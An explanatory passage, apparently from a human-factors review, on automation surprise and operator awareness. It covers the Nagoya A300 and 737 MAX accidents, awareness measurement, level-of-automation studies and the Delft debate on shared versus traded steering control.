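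Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, recommend correcting a pilot's wrong model of the automation by teaching what each mode controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it does after reaching a target. They don't think pilots need to know the engineering. The crew that flew past its descent point, for example, needed to know which cruise altitude the descent mode was using. Trippe and Mauro recommend addressing missing information with displays that show the path the system will actually fly, so that a pilot can catch a mistaken entry before the aircraft acts on it.

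The evidence comes from reports that pilots sent to NASA's incident reporting system in 2012. Of 558 reports that mentioned automation, 234 described a surprise. In 64% of those cases, the aircraft's speed or path had changed substantially without the crew noticing. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when air traffic control often changes its instructions, and only 13% came during cruise. Air traffic controllers spotted 69% of the course deviations before the pilots or at the same time.

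Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases, and in 140 of them it was something the pilots had done. In 73 of those 140, the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, often by reprogramming the system at a busy time, so the remedies include simpler arrival and approach procedures as well as better training and displays. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how often surprises happen. The analysis also doesn't establish how many of the 234 surprises came from a wrong model and how many from missing information.

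Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested mental models more directly by asking 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. Between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the case, and fewer succeeded as the automation became more complex. Success was unrelated to flying experience, experience with automation or where the pilots had received their automation training. Pilots therefore seem unlikely to acquire a correct model simply by flying more hours.

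The two causes are less separate in practice than Mauro's distinction suggests. Sarter and Woods point out that weak feedback also keeps pilots from learning, because they cannot correct a mistaken idea of the system if they never clearly see what it did. A display of the predicted path could also help a pilot with the wrong model, by showing that the aircraft will stay level before the pilot understands why. Mauro's distinction is most useful for explaining why a remedy has failed. For example, a training course may fail because it leaves pilots with the same hard-to-read display.

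### China Airlines flight 140 at Nagoya

On the night of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, and 264 of the 271 people on board died. The pilots and the autopilot had been working against each other, each controlling a different part of the tail.

An airliner's horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, and the elevator is a hinged surface along its rear edge. Pushing or pulling the control column moves the elevator. The whole stabiliser can also tilt. Pilots normally use this adjustment, called trim, so they don't have to keep pressing on the column. On the A300 the stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevator, so if the two oppose each other for long enough, the stabiliser's effect exceeds the elevator's.

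According to the FAA's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, the first officer was flying the approach by hand, with the autothrottle on, when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. A go-around is an abandoned landing in which the aircraft climbs away to try again.

| Height | What the automation did | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 ft | The autothrottle entered go-around mode and added thrust | The first officer triggered the lever by accident |
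| About 1,040 ft | The extra thrust levelled the aircraft off for 15 seconds | The captain told him to disengage the mode and return to the descent path |
| Down to about 880 ft | The autopilot, also in go-around mode, tilted the stabiliser to its nose-up limit | The first officer had engaged the autopilot, and kept pushing the column forward |
| About 700 ft | The autopilot was off, but the stabiliser stayed at its limit. Stall protection then added thrust | The first officer had reduced thrust, and the aircraft was slowing |
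| About 510 ft | The stabiliser was still at its limit | The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward |

The captain could not get the nose down, so he called for a go-around. The A300's engines hang below its wings, and their extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet with its nose pitched up as much as 53 degrees, lost speed, stalled and fell.

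On flight 006 the autopilot had hidden the problem, but at Nagoya the first officer's own push on the column hid what the autopilot was doing. The push balanced the growing nose-up trim, so the aircraft kept descending while the stabiliser moved further out of position.

He could feel the column getting heavier, but he could not tell where the force was coming from, even though some steering systems deliberately use such forces to inform the driver. He tried to relieve it with the trim switch on the column, but the design disabled the switch while the autopilot was on. The captain's hands were off the controls during these seconds, and he was surprised by how strong the resistance was when he took over.

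An indicator between the pilots' seats showed the stabiliser's position, and the trim wheels beside it turned as the stabiliser moved. Both were outside the view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in a dark cockpit. The aircraft also had a sound to warn of stabiliser movement, but it worked only when a pilot was using the trim switch, so it was silent for the 30 seconds or so in which the autopilot and the first officer opposed each other.

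Airbus had described the hazard in the operating manual. In most modes, pushing or pulling the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force would disconnect the autopilot. In the landing and go-around modes, the same push would override the autopilot's command to the elevator, but the autopilot would keep moving the stabiliser. The manual warned that this could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim, and told pilots not to change the aircraft's path with the controls unless they had disconnected the autopilot. The pilots had to remember this exception during a night approach that was already going wrong.

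### Who or what was to blame at Nagoya?

According to the FAA's summary, Japan's accident investigation commission focused on the crew. It found they had continued the approach with the automatic system in go-around mode, did not understand the conflict between the stabiliser and the elevator, and could not recover once the aircraft had pitched up. It also criticised how they divided their tasks and how the captain took control. The investigators believed a crew who fully understood the system would have disconnected the autopilot and flown by hand.

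But the commission also supported explanations based on design and training. It concluded that the aircraft gave the crew inadequate warning of the stabiliser's movement. It asked China Airlines and the Taiwanese authorities to improve training on the automatic flight system. It asked Airbus and the French authorities to change how the autopilot disconnects, add protection against prolonged override, improve the warnings and rewrite parts of the manual. The NTSB recommended that the autopilot disconnect in every mode when a pilot applies a set force, and that pilots get a noticeable alert whenever the stabiliser moves.

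Earlier incidents strengthen the case against the design because they make it hard to blame the mistake on one crew. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews of similar Airbus aircraft had also pushed against an autopilot that was trimming nose-up. Near Moscow in 1991, the nose of an A310 rose to about 88 degrees, and the aircraft went through four cycles of climbing, stalling and diving before the crew recovered. They believed throughout that the autopilot was still on.

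The 1989 incident, at Helsinki, shows that the pilots' actions mattered too. The captain accidentally triggered the go-around levers at about 860 feet and pushed against the autopilot, much as the first officer did at Nagoya. He disconnected the autopilot before the stabiliser reached its limit and eventually recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand, but only narrowly, after the nose had risen more than 35 degrees and the speed had fallen to 94 knots.

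Airbus had already issued a remedy in June 1993, a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. The Nagoya conflict began above that height. Airbus recommended the change, but no regulator had made it compulsory, and China Airlines decided to install it only when the flight control computers needed repair. Airbus had also sent operators summaries of the earlier incidents, but the commission thought they lacked the detail airlines needed to understand the danger. After the accident, the French and US authorities made changes to the computers mandatory.

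Woods and Sarter prefer to call these accidents breakdowns in coordination. Designers had told them that the system "performed as designed" and blamed erratic pilots, while others blamed excessive automation. But a mode error, for example, depends on both the pilot and the design, so neither explains it alone. Woods and Sarter also warn that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" explains no more. Their description fits Nagoya, but it does not determine what to fix first. The modification did not depend on each pilot remembering an exception under stress, which is a practical reason to put it ahead of another warning in the manual.

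### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a system called MCAS repeatedly trimmed their noses down. Boeing had included MCAS to make the MAX pitch and feel like the previous generation of 737. MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. On Lion Air flight 610, the first to crash, the left sensor gave false readings, and MCAS responded to them as it was programmed to.

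Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain why the pilots' natural reaction, pulling back on the control column, did not stop MCAS. The 737 has a switch at the base of the column to stop runaway trim. If the autopilot is wrongly trimming the nose down, pulling the column back trips the switch and stops the trim motor. But MCAS was meant to push the column forward while a pilot was pulling it back, and the switch would have interrupted it. Boeing therefore disabled the switch while MCAS was active. A pilot who could not tell which system was trimming would find that the same pull sometimes stopped the movement and sometimes did nothing. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode problem because the system was entirely predictable to its designers but not to the pilot.

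The Lion Air crew were in difficulty before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and kept going. Within seconds, the crew saw alerts that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The 737 has largely separate instruments and computers for each pilot, and the crew must work out which side has failed. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it.

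They then retracted the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings at low speed. This was normal after takeoff, but it also armed MCAS, which the crew did not know existed. When the nose went down, the captain extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive, and corrected the trim. Barshi and colleagues believe that the aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended. The crew retracted them again, for reasons that do not appear in the published cockpit transcript, and MCAS resumed.

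The captain used the trim switch under his thumb to stop each MCAS command and bring the nose back up, through 21 activations. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Barshi and colleagues suggest that the captain may not have been fully aware of his corrections, because the shaking column could have made the forward pressure harder to feel. They also attribute the first officer's trouble with the checklist to stress. Both readings are plausible, but the transcript cannot confirm what either pilot felt or noticed. The handover is clearer. The captain, rather than an automated system, had kept the aircraft level without mentioning his corrections, so the first officer could have had little idea of the effort involved.

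Crew performance and unfinished procedures are therefore part of the explanation. Completing the checklist could have shown the pilots which airspeed indicator was reliable and that the aircraft was not about to stall, and a few words at the handover might have prepared the first officer for the next MCAS command. But nothing in either pilot's training would have led him to suspect the system behind those commands. The transcript from the Indonesian investigation is consistent with all these explanations, and Barshi and colleagues focus on the mismatch between how the aircraft worked and how its pilots could have understood it.

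The second accident, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, complicates the argument that the pilots only needed to know about MCAS. Barshi and colleagues, citing the Ethiopian investigation, write that this crew supposedly knew about the system and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. They do not analyse that flight in detail, so their account doesn't show how much the training helped. In Mauro's terms, learning about MCAS would improve a pilot's model but wouldn't show which system was moving the stabiliser at a given moment. Barshi and colleagues propose that designers look for such mismatches before an aircraft enters service and address them with a prominent mode display, an alert or training.

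## How much awareness do operators lose, and how is it measured?

After a fatal crash, investigators have to infer what the pilots knew, such as whether the Lion Air captain noticed how much he was trimming. In a simulator, researchers can stop the flight and ask pilots what they have noticed. Much of the evidence that automation reduces situation awareness comes from simulated tasks.

### Freezing the simulation

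The best-known way to measure operators' awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed in the 1980s. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation. The simulator records the true state of the situation, so the researcher can mark each answer right or wrong. The simulation then resumes, and usually stops again a few minutes later.

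Suppose a researcher simulated China Airlines flight 006 and paused it at 10:13:10, when the autopilot had turned the control wheel about 20 degrees to the left and could turn it less than 3 degrees further. The researcher could test the captain's perception by asking how far the wheel is turned, his comprehension by asking what the autopilot is correcting for, and his projection by asking whether it can keep the wings level for another two minutes. The captain might answer the first question correctly and the last one incorrectly, which would show the researcher where his awareness had failed.

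The same questions could also change what happens next, since a captain who has just been asked about the control wheel will probably look at it when the flight resumes. Blanking the displays makes SAGAT partly a memory test, so a pilot who has forgotten a number but knows exactly where to find it gets no credit. The researcher also has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the method can't be used in a real aircraft because the flight can't be paused.

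Self-ratings don't interrupt the task. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators fill in a questionnaire about how well they understood the situation. The questionnaire is easy to administer and works outside a simulator, but people can't report a gap they don't know about. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, a pilot who felt well informed until the debriefing would have given himself a good rating.

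A researcher can also make the automation fail and time the operator's response. Response time matters in itself, but the researcher can't tell from the total why an operator was slow. Suppose two operators each take 12 seconds to regain control of a system. One notices the failure after 2 seconds and then struggles with the controls for 10, while the other notices after 9 and regains control in 3. Only the second was slow because of poor awareness. Surprise is also hard to repeat, since an operator who has seen one failure will be watching for the next.

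None of these methods measures awareness in a natural unit. If operators answer 80% of the questions correctly when controlling the system manually and 60% with automation, that doesn't mean they have lost a quarter of their awareness, because the percentages depend on how hard the questions are. The scores are useful mainly for comparing conditions within an experiment.

### Navigation and the telerobot

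In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris published an influential experiment in which students chose routes in a car navigation task with an expert system. At the lowest level of automation, the students decided without help. At the second level, the system recommended a route. At the third, it acted if the student agreed, at the fourth, it acted unless the student vetoed the choice, and at the highest, it decided alone.

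Participants in Endsley and Kiris's study had lower awareness when the system did more of the deciding. They still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the route. When the expert system failed, participants in the low-awareness conditions also made decisions more slowly. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had shifted from working on the problem to passively following the system's solution. If so, a more prominent display would have helped little, since these participants had already seen the data.

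David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley ran a similar comparison in 2000 with a telerobot, a remotely operated robot. Operators handled simulated nuclear materials with automation ranging from none, where they controlled the robot directly, to a largely automated robot that they supervised. With more automation, they tended to perform better in routine work and report less workload, but they also tended to have lower awareness and to perform worse when the automation broke down and they had to control the robot manually.

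*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports another experiment by Endsley and Kaber, with a different result. They used a dynamic control task and varied who generated the options, chose between them and carried out the choice. Awareness was higher when the computer did the choosing. Having the computer carry out the choice helped most in normal operation but made recovery harder after a failure, so awareness and recovery did not necessarily change together.

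### The trade-off between routine work and failure

Researchers call the broader pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves operators performing worse when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested this claim. It shares several authors with a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

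Few of the original studies gave the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each study, it calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls as automation increases. Take every pair of conditions, and let C be the number of pairs in which the outcome is higher with more automation and D the number in which it is lower. If there are no ties,

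τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose that operators answer 80% of awareness questions correctly when controlling a system manually, 60% with a little automation and 70% with a lot. Scores fall from manual control to either level of automation but rise from a little automation to a lot, so two of the three comparisons show a decline and τ is −1/3. If the scores had been 80%, 79% and 78%, with every difference statistically significant, τ would be −1. Tau therefore measures how consistent a decline is, and it can reach −1 even when the decline is small.

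| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence on awareness is weaker than its average suggests. Five of the 11 studies found a decline, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The average decline was statistically significant, with a p-value just under 0.05, but the test looked only for a decline. A test for change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.10, which researchers would not usually count as significant.

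The meta-analysis also looked for a point at which automation becomes riskier. It divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In medicine, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. Six studies compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that also helped choose an action. Their average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

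The second figure is striking, but only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin research group, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The idea that people should keep some role in choosing actions is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but it needs more evidence than these two studies provide.

The meta-analysis found no level of automation that avoided the trade-off altogether. Endsley and Kiris had favoured intermediate levels, but on average each increase in automation brought some further risk. Designers therefore have to weigh the benefits of automation in routine operation against the added risk on the rare occasions when the system fails.

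These experiments also differ from the accidents described earlier. In the meta-analysis, a failure meant that the automation broke down completely and the operator had to do its work by hand. Operators at least have a chance to notice that a system has stopped. On flight 006 and at Nagoya, the autopilot had not broken down.

### Do trained professionals show the same pattern?

Most participants were students who had briefly practised an unfamiliar task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that we can learn little about complex workplaces from such studies. They identified the four studies with other participants.

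| Participants | Routine performance (τ) | After a breakdown (τ) | Situation awareness (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

These results offer little support for the lumberjack effect, but they are too few to rule it out, because only the air traffic controllers had to take over after a breakdown.

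Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a more realistic test with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either without computer help or with one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. The operators handled the fault about equally well at every level. With more automation, their awareness scores were higher, but they also reported more out-of-the-loop problems.

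Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. Here the valve failed while the computer kept working, and a more capable assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off. Each ordering of the conditions had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the fault.

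They also disputed the awareness measure, which was based on operators' judgments of how important different plant readings were in the current situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A SAGAT question would have tested whether the operator knew its actual position. Wickens and colleagues also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had been too quick to discount the operators' own reports, which did fit the lumberjack effect.

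The objection about the valve correctly defends the lumberjack effect, but it also shows how narrow the effect is. On Flight 006, an engine failed while the autopilot kept working, so in that respect the nuclear test resembled the accident more closely than a test with failing automation would have. The two cases differed in what the operators could see, because an assistant that takes people through a procedure shows them much of its work, whereas the autopilot showed the captain little more than a turned wheel.

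The disagreement over what counts as a failure has continued. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) describes four categories that Skraaning and Jamieson have since proposed: failures of a single component, failures that arise from interactions between components, designs that don't fit what people can do or expect, and human and organisational mistakes. This classification can include Nagoya, which a definition based on broken machinery would leave out.

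Balfe's *Impact of Automation* tested automation on realistic tasks in a complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Consistent performance is a practical benefit, but neither result shows that participants understood what the system was doing.

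Results from partly automated cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), opens by describing earlier studies, some of which found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often. Some found that partial automation worsened mental workload, while others found workload about the same as in manual driving. Glances are easier to record in a moving car than answers to awareness questions, but a driver can look at the road without understanding what the car is about to do.

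### When automating one part of the task helps

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that systems can be placed on a single scale, as talk of more or less automation assumes. They cite airlines that began with fixed levels of automation in their policies and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in combinations that don't form a simple order. Adding more detailed levels may not help if the scale itself is wrong.

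Experiments with robot teams give a reason to ask which function a machine has taken over. Lewis and Sycara, in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, review several in which people used simulated robots to search a damaged building. The operators looked for victims through the robots' cameras and marked each victim's position on a map. To mark it accurately, an operator had to know where the robot was, which way it and its camera were pointing, and where the victim was relative to nearby landmarks. Lewis and Sycara therefore used marking accuracy as a sign of awareness.

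In the first experiment, 45 people each controlled teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. One group of 15 did the whole task, and another only searched for victims while the robots followed recorded routes. The search group found more victims, reported less workload and marked positions more accurately. Accuracy fell in both groups as the robot teams grew. However, the search group did not have to supervise a planner that might make mistakes.

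The next experiment came closer to real automation. Sixty pairs of operators each controlled 24 robots, either choosing the routes themselves or letting a path-planning program choose them. The robots covered about the same area either way, but pairs with the program found more victims and marked them more accurately.

The timing results were less favourable to automation. With automated routes, operators marked victims sooner after the victims appeared on camera. But operators who chose the routes themselves marked victims sooner after selecting the robot, which suggests they already knew where the robot was and which way it was facing. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* that automated path planning improved performance but might weaken awareness.

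Operators who planned routes had to pay attention to the map, while those who didn't could watch the cameras. Lewis and Sycara suggest that automation changed what operators were aware of more than it changed their overall awareness. A single awareness score would hide that shift. They also allow that operators with automated routes may have had more time to place their marks carefully.

Automating the cameras, by contrast, made operators less accurate at marking victims' positions. The robots took panoramic pictures at chosen points, and operators searched the pictures when they had time. With four robots, operators using live video found more victims than those using panoramas when a mark had to be within 1.5 or 2 metres of the true position. In a second comparison, with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots, the two groups did about equally well when marks could be up to 2 metres off, but the panorama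 group did worse when the limit was 1.5 metres.

Lost awareness is one explanation. Another is that people with live video could drive a robot closer to a victim and judge the distance better. Either way, accuracy improved when automation helped with one function and fell when it helped with another. None of these comparisons removed the automation partway through, so they don't show how well the operators would have coped without it.

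Poor awareness can also lead people to rely on automation. In *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* (2013), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues let operators choose how much autonomy to give a remote robot. Operators with poor awareness used more autonomy, and their performance suffered even when the automation was reliable. So if a workplace study finds low awareness among heavy users of automation, the low awareness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Endsley and Kiris avoided this problem by setting the level of automation themselves.

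The level of automation can also change during a task. Adaptive automation takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, for example when the operator becomes overloaded. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that it generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. Limited research also suggested that it helped operators recognise failures and recover from them. These findings suggest that the trade-off is a tendency designers can reduce.

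### Does lost awareness explain anything?

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness are folk models, which relabel a failure instead of explaining it. For example, an investigator might learn that a pilot missed a warning, conclude that the pilot had lost awareness, and then give the loss of awareness as the reason for missing the warning. This explanation doesn't describe a process that could have produced the mistake, and it can't be proved wrong because the missed warning is the only evidence for it.

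Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of awareness, workload and trust in 2008. They argued that awareness is distinct from performance, because an operator may understand a situation and still respond badly, or respond well by luck. They also argued that researchers can measure awareness against an objective standard, the true state of the system. They cited many experiments in which the three concepts behaved differently from one another and helped predict what people would do.

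This is a good answer when researchers measure awareness separately, as they do with SAGAT, but not when accident investigators infer lost awareness from the accident itself. Some experiments have the same weakness. The 2014 meta-analysis counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as indirect evidence of lost awareness. Lewis and Sycara inferred awareness from accuracy in marking victims, which was also a measure of performance. Blaming the errors in these cases on low awareness would come close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised.

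Endsley and Kiris compared different levels of automation and found that lower awareness went with slower decisions after the automation failed. This fits the theory that awareness helps operators recover, but participants whose expert system had been making the decisions had also had less practice at making them. That could have slowed them down even if they understood the situation perfectly. To show that awareness matters for recovery, a study would need to measure it before a failure and check whether it predicts how well people recover when they all use the same level of automation.

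## Does steering together with the machine keep the operator aware?

In most of the experiments described so far, a machine took over part of the work, and the operator had to keep track of the machine or take the work back. Some engineers prefer to have the two steer at the same time, so that the operator never stops acting. The NTSB's argument for flying by hand on flight 006 rested on the same idea. But how much an operator can learn from steering with a machine depends on how the designer combines the two inputs.

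### Force on one wheel, or a sum in software

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the person and a motor both apply force to the same steering wheel or lever. The steering wheel still determines where the front wheels point, so the driver feels whatever the motor does. The driver can relax and follow the force or hold firm and override it.

The rule behind the force can be simple. In a driving simulator, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and applied a torque, or turning force, of

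T = K · (0.08 · e_lateral + 0.9 · e_heading)

Here e_lateral is the predicted distance from the lane centre in metres, e_heading is the predicted error in direction in degrees, and K, which was set to 2, controls the overall strength. If the car is about to be 0.3 metres off centre and pointing 0.1 degrees the wrong way, the motor applies about 0.23 newton metres. On an ordinary steering wheel, that is a little over 1 newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a bar of chocolate.

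In input blending, the operator and the machine don't push on anything together. The operator moves a joystick, for example, and software computes the weighted sum introduced earlier from the human input u_h, the machine input u_r and the machine's weight α:

u = (1 − α) · u_h + α · u_r

In *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), Wang, Na and colleagues use the same formula but apply the weight to the human, so a weight of 0.6 can give more control to the human in one paper and to the machine in another.

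Suppose that α is 0.6 and the user pushes the joystick fully forward, an input of +1, while the machine's input is −1. The command is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · (−1) = −0.2, so the robot moves slowly backwards. The joystick is already at its limit, so the user can make the robot go forward only by switching the assistance off. On a haptic lever, the user would feel the same conflict as a push against the hand and could push harder.

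Now suppose that the user's input is +0.5 and the machine's is +1. The command is 0.2 + 0.6 = +0.8. The robot goes the right way, faster than the user asked, but the user can't tell from the motion how much the machine helped. A machine input of +0.9 with a weight of 0.75 would also produce +0.8, and so would a more sensitive joystick with no assistance. If the machine's input then dropped to zero while the software kept blending, the command would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, which would surprise a user who thought most of the command came from their own input.

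Blending can also go wrong when both inputs are sensible. If there is a post in the robot's path and the user steers 1 metre to the left of it while the machine steers 1 metre to the right, the same weights produce a path 0.2 metres to the right of the post's centre, and the robot may hit it. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, uses cases like this to argue against blending, and calls the milder disagreements "autonomy surprise". A safeguard that ignores unsafe human commands can cause trouble too. In one of his examples, the operator hears a lift arriving and knows that the crowd in front of the robot is about to clear, but the safeguard rejects the command to go straight ahead and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd.

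Trautman would instead have the software compare combinations of possible futures for the operator, the robot and its surroundings, and choose the most probable one. The robot could then pass the post on either side, because the software would not average the two routes. He supports this with theorems and thought experiments, but not with data from users, and the method depends on a probability model that he acknowledges nobody has in advance. He also criticises haptic interfaces, although a driver who feels a pull towards the other side of the post has a chance to resist it.

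That chance depends partly on speed. The diagrams in IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016) show two arrangements. In both, visual feedback takes more than 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 5 metres. Only the haptic arrangement adds guidance forces at the steering wheel.

An operator can still feel a force without understanding it, as the first officer at Nagoya did when the control column grew heavy. Force also mainly reflects what the machine is doing now, whereas a driver needs to know what it will do next and what it is capable of. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues, in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, therefore propose adding visual feedback.

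### The Delft debate

For about ten years, David Abbink and Joost de Winter of TU Delft in the Netherlands argued in front of their students about whether drivers should share or trade control with a machine. A third researcher, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, then looked for common ground, and the three published the debate as *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022).

Abbink argues for haptic shared control. He blames the familiar problems of automation on the decision to trade control, and thinks aviation can manage them because airlines select and train pilots, fly them in pairs and usually have more time to respond. Drivers have none of these advantages. Operators of highly automated systems tend to be surprised when the level of automation changes, according to COHSE's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019), a University of Michigan project description. Haptic shared control needs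 fewer of these changes, because a driver who disagrees with the machine can steer against it without turning it off.

Abbink expects the continuous force to help drivers feel the machine's limits, trust it about as much as its reliability warrants and keep up their skills. The force also draws on reflexes, which are faster than a reaction to a warning light. His laboratory built an accelerator pedal that uses the same automation as adaptive cruise control but turns its output into a force under the driver's foot. He reports that drivers responded to failures more quickly with this pedal.

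Both sides discuss an experiment that Flemisch and others published in 2008, in which a simulated sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been steering with haptic guidance stayed in their lane, while every driver who had been using the automation left the road.

De Winter doesn't dispute this result, but he considers such a badly timed failure too rare to settle the question. He finds the benefits of haptic guidance small in ordinary driving. On a narrow road, it reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. On a wider one, two versions of the guidance reduced it from 23 centimetres to 14 and 16. In one car-following study, drivers with a haptic pedal did slightly worse than drivers without one. De Winter sees little point in keeping a person involved in staying in a lane and keeping a steady distance, because machines already do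 both better than people.

De Winter also doubts that force on the steering wheel keeps drivers informed. The force can be too weak to feel when the car is on its target path or the driver's grip is light, so the driver can't tell whether the system is on. He points out that commercial systems need status lights, as well as warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel. When the driver tries to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, they push against each other. In research on cars already on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control. Discomfort is one possible explanation.

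De Winter's strongest numbers concern emergencies and come from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues. In the study, the automation steered around a pedestrian, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. In the traded condition, the automation disconnected the steering wheel so that the driver could not interfere. In the haptic conditions, drivers felt either strong or weak guidance. De Winter assumes that the automation would steer correctly in 99% of emergencies and into traffic in 1%. He then expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with traded control, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

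These totals allow a rough calculation of what happened in each case. If the automation is right in a fraction r of emergencies, the expected number of collisions is

1,000 · [r · c + (1 − r) · b]

where c is the collision rate when it steers correctly and b is the rate when it steers into traffic. With the wheel disconnected, c is 0 and b is 1. With strong guidance, a total of 55 means that c was about 5%, whatever the value of b. With weak guidance it was more than 20%. Drivers hit something in over a fifth of those emergencies even though the machine was steering the right way, because avoiding the collision still required their cooperation.

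De Winter adds that traded control would cause fewer collisions than strong guidance even if the automation were right only 75% of the time and caused a crash otherwise, which would mean 250 collisions per 1,000 emergencies. For strong guidance to do worse than that, b has to be above roughly 85%, so most drivers failed to stop automation that they could feel steering them into traffic. Bhardwaj and colleagues warned that strong automation may be too hard to override when it is faulty. Guidance that was weak enough to resist helped drivers less when the automation was right.

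Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act only at the last moment and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of discarding a counterexample. De Winter has a point if the aim is to prevent road deaths. But Abbink's objection is fair if the question is awareness, since an emergency tests whether drivers can avoid an obstacle, not whether they have been following what the machine is doing. De Winter also assumed the 99% figure, which nobody measured on the road.

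Petermeijer considers it plausible that physical contact keeps drivers engaged, but sees little evidence for it. He suggests that after long use, drivers might stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel. He also notes that only a few studies have directly compared shared and traded control. In one, on a test track, the same algorithm guided the car close past a parked one under both types of control. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those with shared control could correct it but felt it pushing back. The drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer expects that both could annoy people.

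As common ground, Petermeijer proposes choosing between shared and traded control according to how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the driver will get. Mercedes-Benz's hands-off system worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, where it could give the driver 10 seconds to take over. Petermeijer favours traded control in such conditions, provided the car can also bring itself to safety. In most urban driving, no system can guarantee that much warning, so he favours shared control, or at least keeping the driver's hands near the wheel. In the most complex traffic, drivers may have to switch off even shared control. De Winter and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and expect the range of conditions suited to traded control to grow as automation improves.

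### What happens when the guidance stops

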